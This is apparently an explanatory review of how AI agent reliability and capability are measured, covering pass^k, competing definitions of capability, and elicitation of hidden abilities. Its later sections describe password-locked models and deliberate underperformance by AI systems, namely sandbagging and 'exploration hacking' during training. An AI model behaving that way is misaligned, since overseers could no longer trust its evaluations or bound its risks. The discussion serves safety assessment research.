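The study's preprint used a different version of this score, which divided a variance estimate that was slightly too large for the purpose by p(1 − p). As a result, every task with mixed results scored zero. Under the corrected formula, four successes in five runs score 0.36. Five runs still make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its runs will sometimes agree by luck, so its average score over many five-run tests would be 0.2. Princeton's researchers chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate the results of further runs.

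The score can also fall when a model gains new abilities. In the earlier ten-task example, Model A's gains came from sharpening and Model B's from expansion:

| Measure | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| pass^5 | 7.9% | 39.4% | 12.0% |

Model B is at least as good as the original on every task, yet its outcome consistency falls by two thirds. The original failed tasks 8 to 10 every time, while Model B succeeds on them 60% or 70% of the time. A drop in this score after training may therefore be a sign of expanded capability. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly in part because they get mixed results on tasks that smaller models always fail. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55.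 Rabanser and colleagues see a similar effect within GAIA, where some models are more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they keep failing them.

Outcome consistency becomes more useful alongside accuracy. Expanding (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks gives:

pass^2 = average success rate − (1 − outcome consistency)/4

Two of the study's results pages, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*, show how much accuracy matters. On the verified airline tasks, the two models have similar outcome consistency, at 0.76 and 0.80, but Claude 3 Haiku succeeded 20.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time. By the formula, the chance of two successes in a row is about 14% for Claude 3 Haiku and 55% for GPT-5.2. Both estimates are slightly high because they rely on success rates from only a few runs.

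### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn to keep those tasks away from it, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. This difference disappears at perfect accuracy, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately, because current agents are far from perfect accuracy and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

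The objection gets stronger as success rates approach 1, but how close they need to be for it to hold depends on how often the agent will be used. Suppose two agents are both 99% accurate. The first fails 1% of the time on every task, and the second always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Their outcome-consistency scores are almost the same, at 0.96 and 1.00. Over 100 attempts at each task, however, pass^100 is 37% for the first agent and 99% for the second.

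Pass^k is at least 1 − k(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, because the chance of any failure in k attempts can't exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt. An accuracy of 99.99% therefore guarantees a pass^100 of at least 99%, however the failures are distributed. So the objection holds for consistency when the failure rate is far below one in k. Long tasks raise the same problem within a single attempt, since one wrong step among many can ruin the result.

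High accuracy gives less assurance about the other three properties:

- An agent that is 99% accurate on one wording of its tasks may do much worse on another. With a rewording score of 0.76, the lowest in the study, its accuracy would fall to 75%. Testers can include many wordings in the accuracy score, but users will still come up with new ones.
- If the agent always states 100% confidence, its predictability score is 0.99, yet its confidence gives no warning of the failures that remain.
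- If every failure deletes a customer's records, the safety score is also 0.99, since violations of maximum severity occur in 1% of tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage and on how many customers the agent serves.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. Variety can also help someone who can make many attempts and check them with a verifier.

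### Coding and customer-service agents in 2026

Recent agent benchmarks show that success rates are often still far from the range where consistency takes care of itself. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, tested coding agents on 284 tasks that software engineers had written. The agents had to answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or reorganise code without changing what it does. Each agent made three attempts per task. The results include:

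| Model and scaffold | Average success rate | All three attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

Across the agents, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts was two to three times the share solved all three times. If GPT-5.4 in Codex had had the same 43.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 8% of them all three times. The actual share was higher, so the agent was much more dependable on some tasks than on others, as GPT-4o was on τ-bench. Its average also implies that it solved between 21% and 43% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

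A comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 supports the reply to the redundancy objection. Their average success rates differ by 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error, but the share of tasks solved on all three attempts was 8.5 points higher for Opus. Someone who chose between them on accuracy alone would miss most of that difference.

The scaffold matters too. GPT-5.4's average was 5.5 points higher in OpenAI's own Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, but the share of tasks it solved every time was only 0.3 points higher. Codex seems to have helped mainly on tasks the model solved in some attempts but not others, though some of the difference may be chance.

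Grading may add some inconsistency. A language model marked the answers about codebases, and each answer had to pass every check on a list that averaged 10.5 items. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a model mark 30 answers five times each, all five marks agreed on 99.2% of the checks. If disagreements were independent, about 8% of answers would still have at least one check on which the marks differed, which is too few to explain most of the mixed results.

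Training can greatly raise a model's average success rate and still leave a large gap between how often it succeeds once and how often it succeeds several times in a row. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 solutions to simulated business tasks. A stronger model had written the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that left the database in the correct state. Fine-tuning raised the model's average success rate from 40.7% to 77.5% on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telecom support. A separate version that combined a smaller round of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reached 79.5%.

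On the retail tasks, the fine-tuned model succeeded 81.6% of the time, but its pass^4 was 56.1%. On the telecom tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model's pass@k approached 100% as the number of attempts grew. Zeng and colleagues call this a "capability-consistency gap" and suggest that small deviations early in a long conversation can lead to errors the agent doesn't recover from. The simulated customer's wording can also change between runs, so a low pass^4 on this benchmark may reflect weak robustness as well as inconsistency under identical conditions.

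## When a task counts as within a model's capability

Whether training has expanded a model's capability depends on what the model could do beforehand, and researchers have different standards for what counts as being able to do a task. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one of 1,000 attempts before training and one of six afterward. From the same results, one researcher may conclude that the model could already prove the theorem and has become more reliable, while another may conclude that it couldn't prove the theorem before and now can.

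Four definitions cover most of this disagreement. If p is the success rate on a task, a model can do the task when:

- p is greater than zero;
- at least one of k attempts succeeds, where k is a fixed sampling budget;
- p is at least as high as a chosen threshold;
- the model would succeed reliably under suitable conditions, such as a better prompt, even if it fails under ordinary ones.

### Definitions that use only the success rate

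Almost every task meets the nonzero-rate definition. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Every token is therefore possible at every step, so the model can produce any text that fits within the length limit. By this definition, even a very weak model can do any task whose correct answer is short enough.

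The exception comes from a common sampling setting called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. Yue and colleagues set that total to 95% in their tests. A solution that needs a discarded token has a probability of exactly zero, which becomes positive again if the tester turns top-p off. Under the nonzero-rate definition, changing this one setting would therefore add or remove a vast number of capabilities without changing the model's weights.

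A tester can set a fixed budget of attempts and count the tasks the model solves within it. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of k sampled solutions is correct, and they argue that budgets of 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. The result depends partly on chance. If a model's success rate on a task is one in k, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is about 63% when k is large, so it can pass the test on one run and fail on another.

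A tester can remove luck from the budget definition by requiring a high chance of success within the budget instead of an observed success. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, a task has at least a 95% chance of being solved within k attempts when p is at least 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The minimum p is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.29% for 1,024. The budget definition then becomes a threshold definition, with a lower threshold for a larger budget.

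The choice of threshold can change which model comes out ahead, as it did for Qwen and Mistral. The same happened when Dragoi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with several types of reinforcement learning. At a threshold of 20%, the model trained with GRPO covered more of the test problems than the one trained with GSPO (22.7% against 20.3%), but at 80% the GSPO model covered more (15.4% against 12.0%).

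### Two thresholds with a band between them

With a single threshold, a task can cross the line when its success rate has barely moved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, avoid this by using two thresholds, which sort tasks into three groups:

- Tasks with a success rate below about 0.023 form the "Null Set", which they treat as out of reach.
- Tasks with a success rate of at least 0.125 form the "Feasible Set".
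- Tasks in between are "transitional".

A task therefore has to become more than five times as likely to succeed before it can move from out of reach to feasible.

The lower threshold comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If a task's success rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n failures in a row, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n, which is 0.023 for 128 attempts. The upper threshold is 1/8, the rate at which eight attempts produce one success on average.

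By the rule of three, a run of 128 failures is good evidence that a task's success rate is below 2.3%, but a rate below 2.3% doesn't mean that 128 attempts will all fail. If the rate is 2%, at least one of 128 attempts will succeed 92% of the time. The Null Set therefore includes tasks that a model would usually solve within 128 attempts, and "out of reach" describes only tasks with rates well below 2.3%.

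The upper threshold is also weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest when they say it marks tasks that a model can solve reliably. At a success rate of 0.125, a model fails all eight attempts about a third of the time.

The lower threshold also depends on how many attempts the tester can run. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row put the success rate below 0.037%, with 95% confidence. A tester who can run that many attempts could set the lower threshold more than 60 times lower than Wang and colleagues did.

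### Competence and performance

A success rate describes what a model does under particular test conditions, and those conditions can hide what it knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a relevant distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, while performance is how the system behaves when a test requires that knowledge. For example, native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the correct past tense. Someone who has never learned Mandarin, by contrast, fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge.

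Psychologists separate the two kinds of failure by removing obstacles and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But babies have poor control of their hands, so researchers instead showed them objects that seemed to float without support. The babies stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall.

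Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that competence is missing. A chimpanzee may fail to learn English because its vocal tract can't produce the sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak.

Language models also fail for superficial reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell by almost half after further pretraining. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, so the marking software didn't accept it. A training error had stopped the model from learning when to end its text. Fixing that error while using the same training data raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4,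 which was higher than before the further pretraining. If capability were defined by success rate, the model would have lost its ability to reason and then regained it.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin build this distinction into their definition of a capability. They identify a language model with the function that its weights compute. They treat everything else that affects the output, including the prompt's wording and the sampling settings, as background conditions. A capability covers a range of cases, which they call queries. For adding two-digit numbers, each pair of numbers is a query.

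They begin with what they call the orthodox analysis, which they think most machine-learning researchers use. On this analysis, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions in which it succeeds reliably across the queries. So a model can have a capability that it doesn't show under an ordinary prompt, as long as another prompt would bring it out.

Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the label on each vase, or he may be picking the vases in the best condition, which happen to be the real ones. Either way, he can't detect forgeries in general. Their machine learning example is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by answering yes when the sentences shared enough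 words. Its performance dropped on examples researchers wrote to make that shortcut fail.

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to count only the outputs that are attempts at the task. A model has a capability if there are background conditions in which its attempts reliably succeed. An output is an attempt if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task. They call this "trying", but they don't assume that models have intentions.

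One suggested behavioural test for whether an output is an attempt at a task is to change the input in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that shouldn't, and check that the output changes only in the first case. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the prompt were instead "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the answer would still be 57, but it wouldn't change when the numbers did, so it wouldn't count as an attempt at addition.

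To apply the definition, a tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts at the task, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under any one set. How reliable they need to be depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful capability, such as writing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

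The conditional analysis and a success-rate threshold can give very different results. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for a certain kind of program but always writes a correct one when it doesn't refuse. Its success rate is 5%, which is below Wang and colleagues' threshold for a feasible task. If further training removes the refusals, the rate rises to 100% and the task counts as feasible. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model could already write these programs, and the training only made it attempt them more often.

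If testers discard non-attempts and training has stopped a model from ever attempting a task, they have no outputs to judge, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that most people would say such a model had lost the capability. They offer an amendment from the philosophy of action that requires the attempt to be practically available to the model. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as an attempt. Testers must then decide how low that probability can be before they should treat it as zero, a question the definition seemed to avoid.

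The behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. For tasks such as translation, almost any change to the text changes the correct answer, so there may be no harmless change to try. Harding and Sharadin expect some cases to require looking inside the model.

### How much training can count as bringing out an ability?

A looser version of the conditional definition would also count what a model could do after suitable training. Harding and Sharadin don't adopt it, because they treat a fine-tuned model as a different model. But if a model succeeds after very little fine-tuning, they regard this as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

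One of Firestone's examples shows what happens without a limit on the training. Many image-recognition networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture. Researchers retrained some of these networks on pictures in which texture didn't indicate what the object was, and the networks began to use shape. Firestone concludes that they could already classify by shape before the retraining but hadn't needed to.

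That is a reasonable conclusion about what this kind of network can learn. If researchers used it to decide what a particular trained model can do, no training could ever count as expanding its capability, because any success would prove that the capability was already there. A tester who counts fine-tuning as a way to bring out an ability therefore has to limit the fine-tuning.

### Four hard cases

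The definitions give different results for cases that researchers often use to argue about capability. The table uses a budget of 1,024 attempts and Wang and colleagues' upper threshold of 0.125.

| Case | Nonzero rate | One success in 1,024 attempts | Rate of at least 0.125 | Conditional analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random typing that would eventually produce a proof | Yes | No | No | No |
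| Guessing among 30 possible answers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One success in 1,000 attempts | Yes | 64% of the time | No | Depends on whether checking and retrying count as background conditions |
| Reliable success, but only after a particular phrase | Yes | Only with the phrase | Only with the phrase | Yes, unless the phrase gives away the answer |

Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it produces any particular 50-token proof on average once in 10^250 attempts. Under the nonzero-rate definition, UNIFORM can prove every theorem whose proof fits within its length limit, so the definition is too broad to be useful.

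The budget definition rules UNIFORM out, but only because nobody can run enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. A threshold excludes it for any success rate worth choosing. The conditional analysis excludes it because no prompt would help and because its outputs don't depend on the question, so any proof it produced would be a coincidence.

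Unlike random typing, guessing among a few possible answers can succeed in a realistic number of attempts. Someone who picks at random from 30 possible answers is right 3.3% of the time and has a 98.7% chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts.

Dragoi and colleagues ran into this problem with a set of probability questions whose correct answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per question, the original Qwen model solved every question at least once (a pass@k of 1), but its coverage fell quickly when they required a modest success rate, such as 20%. On a harder set of probability questions, the original model solved far more than the versions trained with reinforcement learning when each model had many attempts. But most of its apparent strength came from questions it solved in fewer than 1% of attempts, and its coverage dropped sharply at a threshold of only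 2.5%.

These results could come from guessing, but a model that worked out the answer properly once in 1,000 attempts would also solve almost every question within 8,192. Pass@k with a large k therefore can't distinguish guessing from reasoning when there are few possible answers. For this reason, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind some correct mathematics answers. They consider guessing much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass every unit test.

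A threshold helps only if it is well above the success rate of random guessing. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, which would put every such question in Wang and colleagues' Feasible Set. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a method for training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison because guessing inflates the results. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as present only if average performance stays significantly above a baseline. Even so, a model that can rule out 25 of 30 answers and then guesses among the other five will be right 20% of the time without working out an answer.

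In Harding and Sharadin's test, if the tester changes a question so that another answer becomes correct, a guesser's answers won't follow the change. The partial guesser's answers would follow it to some extent, so this test doesn't give a clear result for the partial guesser either.

Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem once in every 1,000 attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is 12% with 128 attempts, 64% with 1,024 and 99.97% with 8,192. Its success rate per attempt, 0.1%, is far below both of Wang and colleagues' thresholds.

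If unit tests can check each program in a second, the user can run the model until a program passes. At one cent per attempt, a solution would cost about $10 on average. If the task is instead to write a proof, and an expert needs ten minutes to check each attempt, finding a correct proof would take the expert about 167 hours on average. Someone who can't check the results at all has to pick one and will be wrong 99.9% of the time. The success rate is the same in all three situations, so every definition based on it gives the same result for all three unless the budget or threshold partly depends on how hard the results are to check.

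Automated checks have to be very accurate when successes are rare. If about one in 1,000 of a model's programs is correct, and unit tests accept one wrong program in 1,000, about half of the programs that pass will be wrong.

Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a user can do with it. Here, a programmer with good unit tests can solve the problem using the model, although a single attempt by the model almost never succeeds. Their definition doesn't settle whether the model itself has the capability. They count changes to the sampling procedure as changes in background conditions, and retrying until a test passes could be seen as such a change. But they also say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the whole system as a new model, and that this boundary is largely a matter of convention. The clearest description is that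 the model, verifier and 8,192 attempts together can solve the problem, but the model can't do so reliably on its own.

Suppose a model almost never solves a type of problem under an ordinary prompt, but solves 90% of such problems when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Under a budget or threshold criterion, the task counts as within the model's capability only when the prompt contains the phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase will report that the model can't do the task.

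Under the orthodox analysis, the model has the capability because some prompt brings it out. By the same reasoning, a model would be capable of addition if the prompt contained the answer and asked the model to repeat it. Harding and Sharadin rule this out by requiring that outputs be attempts at the task. Their requirement still allows a phrase such as "work through the problem step by step", which gives no information about the answer.

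Balasubramanian and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires performance to survive minor changes in the wording of both the question and the prompt. If replacing one word of the phrase brings the success rate back to almost zero, they would call the capability latent rather than present, meaning that prompting or a direct change to the model's internal activity can bring it out. They call a capability absent only if the model has to acquire it through training.

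Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test is ambiguous here. The model passes if the tester rewords only the problem and keeps the phrase, but fails if the tester also rewords the phrase, because its answers then change even though the problem is the same. In their wider argument, Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as part of the background conditions, which is a reason to keep the phrase. In practice, a company can rely on the phrase if it controls its own prompts, but not if its customers write them.

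### One change, several verdicts

Wang and colleagues give an example in which training makes each step of a five-step task more reliable, raising the task's success rate from 0.24% to 16.8%. This change counts as expanded capability under some of the definitions but not others.

| Definition | Before training (0.24%) | After training (16.8%) | Has capability expanded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero success rate | Can do it | Can do it | No |
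| At least one success in 8 attempts | 2% chance | 77% chance | Probably |
| At least one success in 128 attempts | 27% chance | Over 99.9% chance | Probably |
| At least one success in 1,024 attempts | 92% chance | Over 99.9% chance | Probably not |
| Thresholds of 0.023 and 0.125 | Out of reach | Feasible | Yes |
| Success rate of at least 50% | Can't do it | Can't do it | No |
| Conditional analysis | Depends on the best prompt | Depends on the best prompt | Depends on both |

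Wang and colleagues write that the original model would have no successes in 128 attempts. That is the most likely result, but the model has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, in which case a tester would count the task as within its capability.

To apply the conditional analysis, the tester would have to look for better prompts. If one of them also raised the original model's success rate to 16.8%, training would only have made that prompt unnecessary. If the best prompt the tester found reached only 1%, there would be a good case that training had expanded the model's capability, provided that 16.8% is reliable enough for the task.

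Wu and colleagues report a similar conflict in real results. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on difficult graph-colouring puzzles before and after a long course of RLVR. The share of puzzles solved in one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both versions solved all the puzzles when allowed 2,048 attempts at each. The researchers therefore describe the puzzles as already within the original model's reach.

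A company that delegates only tasks with a success rate of at least 90% would draw a very different conclusion from the same results. The original model averaged 12%, so it reached 90% on at most about 13% of the puzzles, since a larger share would have raised its average above 12%. The trained model averaged 96%, so it must have reached 90% on at least 60% of them. Training therefore brought about half the puzzles or more up to the company's threshold.

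Sharpening that moves a task above a stated threshold therefore also counts as expansion relative to that threshold. Wu and colleagues show this with a simple mathematical model in which training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. No previously impossible correct answer becomes possible, and the relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same, but a question can still move from below a threshold to above it.

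Researchers who claim that training has expanded a model's capability need to state the sampling budget, the success-rate threshold and how they elicited the model's abilities. For example, they might report that the original model's success rate on a task was below 0.1% with the best of 20 prompts, and that the trained model's rate was above 12.5% after the same search. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row for each prompt, so the threshold determines how much testing the claim requires.

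Giving a base model and its trained version the same prompt may not compare them fairly. Yue and colleagues used the same prompt for both and left out the worked examples that testers often give base models, because the examples might have influenced the models' reasoning. Without them, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison should test each model in the conditions where it does best, as long as it is still attempting the task. A prompt that matches the one used in training is likely to suit the trained model better, so some of that model's advantage may come from the prompt.

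## Latent ability: what prompting and fine-tuning bring out, and what they teach

Elicitation is the search for the conditions in which a model performs best. Researchers use prompts, tools or a small amount of training to bring out latent abilities, which ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. But training can also teach new abilities. If a model fails a task, trains on 500 solved examples and then succeeds, the examples may have taught it a new skill or only which of its existing skills to use.

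The training method alone doesn't show whether a model learned a new ability or became better at using one it already had. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. They argue that researchers should ask where the training answers came from and whether the base model could have produced them within a realistic number of attempts.

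### Four methods and what their failures mean

Putting worked examples in the prompt takes the least effort of any method, and it leaves the weights unchanged. If the model then succeeds, it must have had the ability already, unless the prompt supplied it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a translation prompt that includes a French–English dictionary. Failure proves much less, because an untried prompt might still work.

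Tools and scaffolds can also help a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail, for example by letting it run its code and fix the errors. The result then measures the model and its tools together. When an agent fails, the scaffold may be the cause. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* mentions that agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A scaffold that limited them to the human rate might make them look less capable than they are.

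Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the weights, so success is harder to interpret. Li and Liu point out that demonstrations can contain behaviour that the base model would rarely or never produce, so distillation from a stronger model is a plausible source of new ability. Failure is also ambiguous, because there may have been too few demonstrations, or the model may do the task best in a way that no human demonstrator would choose.

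Reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems on which every attempt fails, so it can fail to bring out an ability that demonstrations might still bring out.

Reinforcement learning can also make a very rare answer common without adding new answers. Many versions give each answer a reward R and penalise the model for moving away from the base model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu show that the best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(R/β).

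Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. If β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the success rate reaches 69%. If β is 0.2, the factor is only 148 and the success rate reaches 1.5%. These are theoretical optimums, and a real training run would first have to sample the correct answer. But they show that reweighting alone can raise a success rate from almost zero to over half. Li and Liu count this as elicitation if repeated sampling could have found the answer before training.

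### Tests on models with a hidden ability

When elicitation fails, testers usually can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or their methods missed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a known ability in a model and then checking which methods find it.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with "password-locked" models. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write good code only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model, Pythia-1B. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. They used the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover. They repeated the test with competition mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, and multiple-choice exam questions.

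| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Nearly all the hidden performance on three of the four tasks | A large gap remained in explaining bugs, and multiple choice needed a few hundred examples |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B | More than Llama 7B's own score | Often far below the score with the password, however many demonstrations they used |
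| Reinforcement learning | Most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining bugs | Much weaker results in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution |

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the models must already have had the skill. The results with Llama 7B also suggest existing ability. The locked models became more accurate than the model they were imitating, so they can't have learned all their correct answers from its demonstrations.

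Reinforcement learning took far more work. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, 32,000 attempts in all, and trained on its best 64 answers from each round. Whether reinforcement learning succeeded depended on the model's visible behaviour. Pythia-1B is so bad at competition mathematics that a model imitating it produced very few correct solutions to train on. When the researchers made a locked model produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered none of its ability.

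Unlocking usually spread from one kind of problem to another. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject the researchers had never locked was much less effective, so an assessor who trains a model on a harmless task can't assume that this will bring out a hidden ability on a dangerous one.

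Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden abilities harder to find. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind particular outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while activation steering (adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity) failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the ability in the circuit-broken models. A prompt that brings out all of a model's ability on multiple-choice questions may therefore bring out very little when the model has to write a program. They recommend fine-tuning when testers have the necessary access, and their results suggest that combining methods also helps.

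These models are artificial, and a lock that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that had to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the task with the lock in place from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received the lock afterwards, but the amount was still small.

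Hidden abilities can also arise without anyone planting them. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training pictures. For part of the training, the models drew the wrong thing when asked, but the researchers could get small blue circles by adjusting the models' internal activity. Later in training, the ordinary request worked too. A tester using only ordinary requests would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did. These were toy models, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the result extends to larger generative models.

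### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

A safety assessor wants to be able to say that a model won't score much higher once people are using it than its best score in testing. Redwood Research distinguishes two versions of this claim.

To judge what people could do with the model, the assessor compares the testers with the likely attackers. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than a lone terrorist, but they can't match everyone who works on openly released models. Methods also improve, so the assessor has to repeat the test, which is much easier while the developer keeps the model on its own servers than after it has released the weights.

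The other concerns what the model might do by itself in conditions that differ from the test. The main worry is sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. Fine-tuning can rule this out if three things are true:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal favours the model's best performance over its underperformance.
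3. Training removes the underperformance that the signal penalises.

The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training has no sandbagging to correct.

The second fails when the demonstrations are worse than what the model can do, as they were with Llama 7B. Human demonstrations have the same problem once a model is better than the people who write them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it requires graders who can tell an excellent answer from a decent one.

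The third can fail differently in the two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that recognises which text it didn't write could follow the demonstrations during training, then go back to underperforming when it writes for itself. Developers can make this harder by mixing human and model text unpredictably. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, which is known as exploration hacking. People can counter this by suggesting strategies and checking that the model really tries them.

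Password-locked models give some evidence for the third condition, but only for abilities that somebody already knows how to bring out. Researchers need the score with the password to judge whether they have recovered everything, and they can't build a similar test for an ability that no known method reveals. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its human demonstrators. A failed elicitation attempt is therefore good evidence about what users with similar methods and budgets could bring out, but weaker evidence about what a model can do when it is better than its testers at the task.

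### Counting the information that training supplies

When fine-tuning succeeds, the amount the model had to learn may show whether the training taught it something. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this amount in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to communicate that answer. A probability of 50% takes one bit, 12.5% takes three, and 100% takes none.

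The calculation has three steps:

1. Before the model trains on each example, record how many bits it needs for the correct answer. Add these up over the first pass through the training data.
2. After training, measure the average number of bits that the final model needs per new example, and multiply it by the number of training examples.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

The difference is the excess description length, or EDL. With n training examples:

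EDL = (bits for the n training answers, using the model as it learns) − n × (bits per new answer, using the final model)

Donoway and colleagues explain the first term with an example in which Alice and Bob have the same starting model and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, and both train on each answer before she sends the next, so their models stay identical and later answers usually take fewer bits to send. The second term removes whatever remains unpredictable. If the answers are random, the model may memorise them, but it will be no better at predicting new ones, so the EDL is about zero.

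Two imaginary models have to translate 100 common English words into French, but each prompt contains only the English word. The first model can translate into French and seven other languages and is equally likely to use each, so it gives the French word a probability of one in eight. The second model has learned no French. For each word it has eight equally likely guesses, one of which is right, and learning one word doesn't help it with the others. Both models start with a success rate of 12.5%.

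If each model learns perfectly from every example, one example is enough to show the first model that the answers are in French, but the second has to learn all 100 words.

| Words in training | Accuracy, model that knows French | EDL, model that knows French | Accuracy, model that knows no French | EDL, model that knows no French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 bits | 13% | 0.03 bits |
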